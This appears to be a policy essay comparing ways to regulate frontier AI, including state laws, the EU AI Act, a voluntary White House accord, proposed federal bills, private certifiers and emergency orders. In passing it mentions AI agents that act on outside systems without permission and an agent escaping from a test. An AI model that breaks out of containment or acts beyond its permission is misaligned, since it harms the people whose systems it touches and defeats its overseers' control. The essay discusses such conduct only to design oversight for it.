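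The order cannot cancel a state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only days later, as the National Law Review noted. The order may still deter states that have not yet acted, because a lawsuit is expensive even for a state that wins. California and New York can each let developers meet the state's incident reporting duty by following a federal standard, if that standard is roughly as strict.

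The administration's own approach is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

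The companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone decides what the auditors should check. That is tolerable if the first audits start after that, but it lets the companies pick firms that suit them. No agency can fine a company just for leaving the Accord, though the FTC could treat a broken public promise as deception.

Members of Congress have proposed three stronger measures, none of which was law when Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared them on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so all three conflict with the executive order's aim.

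Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which leaves the regulator free to respond to unforeseen dangers. To meet Justice Jackson's objection in *Chenery*, the regulator would have to explain each decision in terms that other developers could apply.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Of the three, it is closest to the FDA's system, and it would give companies the same strong reason to hand over evidence. But requiring approval before release would not by itself prevent accidents like this year's, which involved unreleased models.

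The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, deals with that problem more directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models before release. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. The draft combines supervision in advance with payment after harm, which is often the best approach in Shavell's model. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not begin until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it this month.

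### Approval, disclosure or later enforcement

Of these measures, only the MONITOR Act relies mainly on advance approval. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on disclosure, and the state holds each company to what it has disclosed. SB 1047 would have relied on later enforcement of a broad duty. The EU combines disclosure to a regulator with orders that can be issued to individual companies before or after harm. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals would also let the government intervene before harm, but by blocking particular models. The Accord relies on private audits.

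| Measure and status in early December 2026 | Fixed in advance | Judged later | Who can update it | Who enforces it | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models covered, safety protocol, ability to shut down | Whether the developer took reasonable care | A state agency, for the models covered | Attorney general | Usually for fines, unless a threat was imminent; not for a court order |
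| SB 53 (in force) | Developers covered, subjects of the framework, reporting deadlines | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Legislature | Attorney general | No, but most reportable incidents involve harm |
| RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Much the same, plus registration | Much the same | Legislature; a state office can add reporting duties | Attorney general, and the office for registration | No, but most reportable incidents involve harm |
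| EU AI Act (Commission enforcing since August 2026) | Duties to assess and reduce risk, presumption at 10^25 operations | Whether the developer has reduced risks enough | Commission, for the threshold; EU legislators, for the duties | Commission's AI Office | No |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Safety teams and auditors by December 31 | Whether internal controls are adequate | The White House and the companies | No regulator; perhaps the FTC, for broken promises | No legal penalty of its own |
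| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Evaluations, but no binding safety standards | Whether a model is too dangerous | Congress is still considering it | New Commerce regulator | No, for blocking a model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Need for approval before release | Whether to approve each model | Congress is still considering it | New Commerce regulator | No |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability to third parties | Whether a model is too dangerous, and how fast capabilities may grow | Its sponsors are still drafting it | New Commerce regulator, and courts for liability | Yes for liability; no for blocking a model |

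## Can the two be combined so that the law keeps up?

Governments can combine rules with case-by-case enforcement, and the combination can keep up with AI if the regulator can judge the evidence developers give it. Most proposals start with something broad or temporary and make it more specific or permanent as officials learn. These proposals tend to fail when the regulator is weak, because developers then write their own rules or choose who checks them.

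### Principles first, rules later

Officials who wrote detailed rules for frontier AI today would have to guess which precautions work. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, would start with a broad principle, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and add specific rules as good practice emerges. For biological weapons, this might work as follows:

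1. A statute requires developers to keep the risk acceptably low.
2. Before releasing a model, a developer gives the regulator a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough.
3. The regulator accepts or rejects the safety case, gives its reasons, and can order changes.
4. Once most successful safety cases rely on the same tests, the regulator recommends those tests in guidance.
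5. If the tests prove reliable, the regulator makes them compulsory.

Some requirements can be specific from the start, such as a list of what developers must report.

The obvious danger is that developers decide what "acceptable" means and a less expert regulator goes along with them. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' incentives differ from the public's. They want independent testing and close supervision, perhaps by officials who work permanently in developers' offices. They also argue that officials can judge a company's precautions much more easily than they can specify them. That is probably true, but a regulator can only judge what it sees, so it may notice a missing test but not an alarming result that the developer left out.

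The argument rests on seven assumptions, including that officials can assess safety cases and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. If any of them is wrong, more detailed rules may be better. US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with specific requirements and becoming more principle-based from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. But nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology first, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

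Since 2024, the EU has come closest to this design, with a broad duty, a voluntary code and powers over individual companies. California, New York and Illinois adopted the parts that were easiest to specify, without the general duty or close supervision. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would add that supervision by having government evaluators test models before both internal and external use.

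Some campaigners want binding standards sooner. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted the government, not AI companies, to set enforceable safety standards, with mandatory independent audits. A regulator could at first meet that demand with a broad standard, as long as it had the final say on what the standard required.

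### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying frontier AI laws to large developers based on their spending, whatever models they build. Its sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company might have to report regularly on dangerous new abilities in any of its systems, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

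Counting training operations is difficult because a law would have to settle whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data. A threshold of 10^26 operations would also almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024 that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

Some dangers also come from the company more than from any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A company might also have one model that is a very capable agent but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has it. Together they could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky.

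A company might try to escape the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking law already addresses this with tests for who controls each company, and such splitting would be easy to spot in so small an industry.

It is harder to deal with dangerous abilities that spread to developers who spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, but argue that the largest developers would still need supervision because they will create the newest dangers. This argument is good for entirely new risks but weaker for biological weapons, since a cheap model somewhat behind the frontier might be dangerous enough.

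A law could also cover any developer whose model shows a listed dangerous ability. But developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, so the regulator or an independent tester would have to test for them. The regulator would have to keep testing models anyway, as the FDA learned from its precertification pilot.

Legislators have partly adopted the idea. California's law combines a computing threshold with a revenue threshold. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have set different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

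### Private certifiers and protection from lawsuits

In a separate proposal, Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would leave most of the supervision to private organisations:

1. A government commission licenses several private certifiers, which must have technical expertise and be independent of the industry.
2. Each certifier publishes its own safety standards.
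3. A developer can choose a certifier, which then audits it every year.
4. While the developer is certified, people cannot sue it in tort for harm caused by users who misuse its models.
5. The certifier can withdraw this protection if the developer breaks the standards.
6. The commission can revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which ends the protection for all of that certifier's clients.

The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so people could still sue over an agent that escaped from a test. Ball defends the protection by comparing AI developers to phone companies, which people cannot sue when they lose money to a phone scam.

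Ball wants certifiers to compete so that they find cheaper and better ways to supervise AI. But they might also compete by being lenient. Step 6 is his safeguard against this, because a developer that joins a lax certifier could lose its protection if another of that certifier's clients makes a mistake.

Suppose a lax certifier saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $100 million. The developer will choose the lax certifier unless doing so raises its yearly chance of losing protection by more than 20 percentage points. Serious accidents are probably too rare to create such a large risk, so the commission would have to revoke certifiers' licences for careless audits before anyone was hurt. Ball's proposal allows this, but officials might well hesitate if a certifier served half the industry, because revoking its licence would expose all those developers to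 lawsuits at once. Fines for certifiers would be a more believable threat.

Capture is also a serious risk. Certifiers would need experts from the AI industry, some of whom might own shares in the companies they audit. Ball suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background. These measures would help, but developers could still switch to a certifier they liked better.

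The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned an evaluator to each developer, evaluators would have little reason to please the companies. But assigning them would remove most of the competition that Ball wants, and it is hard to see how a government could have both that competition and independent evaluators.

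Another drawback is that the protection from lawsuits would remove liability for harms such as ordinary fraud, where Shavell's factors suggest lawsuits can work fairly well if victims can trace the harm. Ball would accept a limit, for example protecting developers only when property damage is below $500 million. That would at least preserve lawsuits over large harms that a big company could still pay for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people.

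California has now adopted part of the idea. Governor Newsom signed two AI auditing laws on September 9, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. Its framework is voluntary, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. The bill was sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the proposal. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors will not be able to carry out the audits the law covers.

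OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared that California's standards would differ from those elsewhere. The state has yet to show that it can keep auditors independent, though OpenAI's support doesn't show that the system favours developers.

### Rules that expire

An expiry date, such as the three-year limit that Cortez and McGarity suggested, has to allow for how long rulemaking takes. If renewing a three-year rule takes two years, the agency must propose the renewal after only one year of experience with the rule. Congress could allow a shorter procedure for renewing a rule unchanged.

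Expiry dates also make a rule easier to abandon, because new leaders could end it by doing nothing. Congress could require the agency to publish its reasons before letting a rule lapse, and allow courts to review those reasons. Congress could also leave a permanent duty of care in place, so that developers would still have to test for biological risks after a detailed list of tests had expired.

Time limits can also apply to deregulation. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The deadline would have pressured Congress to get a federal system working, but developers could release several generations of models in that time.

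### Emergency orders

An emergency order lets a regulator act before it has a suitable rule. Suppose tests show that a new model could help novices make a biological weapon. The regulator orders the developer to stop offering the model and holds a hearing within days. The order expires after 120 days unless the regulator has proposed a rule on the danger, and after a year unless that rule is final.

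OSHA has had a similar power since 1970. If workers face "grave danger", it can issue an emergency standard immediately, but the law gives it six months to replace this with an ordinary one. Courts can still block an emergency standard, as the Supreme Court did in January 2022 with OSHA's requirement that large employers have their staff vaccinated or tested for COVID-19.

Agencies may keep temporary measures for years, as happened with US export controls on chips. A president could also use an emergency order to punish a company for political reasons. Automatic expiry, quick court review and a ban on repeating an order without new evidence would reduce both risks.

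According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, long before most of the bill's other measures took effect. The government could therefore stop a model before publishing the standards the model was supposed to meet. That may be justified in an emergency, but each order would need to explain the danger clearly enough for other developers to avoid it.

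### One regulator, four problems

A hypothetical regulator supervises 15 frontier developers and faces four problems: models that could help make biological weapons, agents that act on outside systems without permission, theft of model weights, and false safety claims. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

The table scores each problem from 0 to 2 on five factors. The scores are rough judgments. The first three show how much the regulator needs to act before harm occurs. If they total less than four, enforcement should lead. If they total four or more, the regulator should use the last two scores to choose between a general rule and separate decisions on each model. A total of three or more on those two favours a rule. The number of cases again includes decisions that never reach a court.

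| Problem | Severity | Irreversibility | Difficulty of detection | Need to act early (of 6) | Number of cases | Agreement on precautions | Case for a rule (of 4) | Leading method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Approval of each model |
| Agents acting without permission | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | General rule |
| Theft of weights | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | General rule |
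| False safety claims | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Enforcement |

For **biological weapons**, the regulator should review a safety case before each major model release. Its decisions could set conditions for similar models, as the FDA's De Novo decisions do for medical devices. A general rule should replace these reviews if experts came to agree on which tests to use and which results were too dangerous, or if hundreds of developers could build such models, because the regulator couldn't review them all. If dangerous models were already free to download, approving new ones would achieve little, and the government should put more money into defences.

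**Agents acting without permission** are the closest call, because the problem only just reaches both cut-offs. A rule could require developers to keep detailed logs, restrict internet access during hacking tests, and report break-ins that caused no harm. Individual cases could settle harder questions, such as whether a company had contained an agent well enough. If monitoring improved enough that companies reliably noticed break-ins within hours and told the victims, case-by-case enforcement should become the main approach. If agents became able to cause lasting damage to a power grid, the rule should be much stricter.

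**Theft of weights** suits a rule because nobody can reliably recover stolen copies, and other industries already use many of the precautions. Developers can limit who has access to the weights, vet their staff and watch for unusually large data transfers. The rule should cover the whole company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, because a thief may get in through a system unrelated to the model. The technical details should expire unless the regulator renews them. If equally capable models were free to download, theft would do the public much less harm and case-by-case enforcement would be enough.

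**False safety claims** are a good subject for enforcement because the law on deception is already fairly clear, and a company can check its own evidence before making a claim. But if the government relies on a claim to decide whether to allow a release, a false one could contribute to an irreversible catastrophe, which would raise both severity and irreversibility to 2. In that case, a rule should require independent checks before release. The regulator should therefore treat a claim in a safety case much more strictly than the same claim in an advertisement.

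### Staff, access and powers

The cost of this system depends mainly on how many models need a full review. Suppose the 15 developers each prepare four releases a year, and a quarter of these are important enough to review. If each review takes six specialists eight weeks, the regulator needs 16 full-time reviewers, assuming that each works 45 weeks a year. It might also need:

- 30 inspectors, two for each developer
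- 10 people to study incident reports and logs
- 10 to check private auditors
- 20 investigators and lawyers.

That makes 86 people, more than twice as many as the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had when enforcement began. At $500,000 each, they would cost $43 million a year, or about $3 million per developer. That is very little for companies that each spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Recruiting them would be harder than funding them, since AI companies can pay far more than governments normally do.

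Inspectors would need access to models before developers used them internally, as well as to logs, security staff and the results of failed tests. Private auditors could do some of the testing, but the regulator should repeat a sample of their work. Congress would have to give the regulator power to:

- demand records and question employees without first accusing the company of breaking the law
- refuse approval for a model, or attach conditions to its release or internal use
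- issue short emergency orders
- write general rules and renew them quickly
- seek fines for violations that caused no harm
- license private auditors, inspect them and remove bad ones.

A government that could afford only ten specialists should start with rules on security, logs and incident reports, because a small staff can check fairly easily whether companies have followed them. If it tried to approve every model, it would have to accept most of what developers told it.
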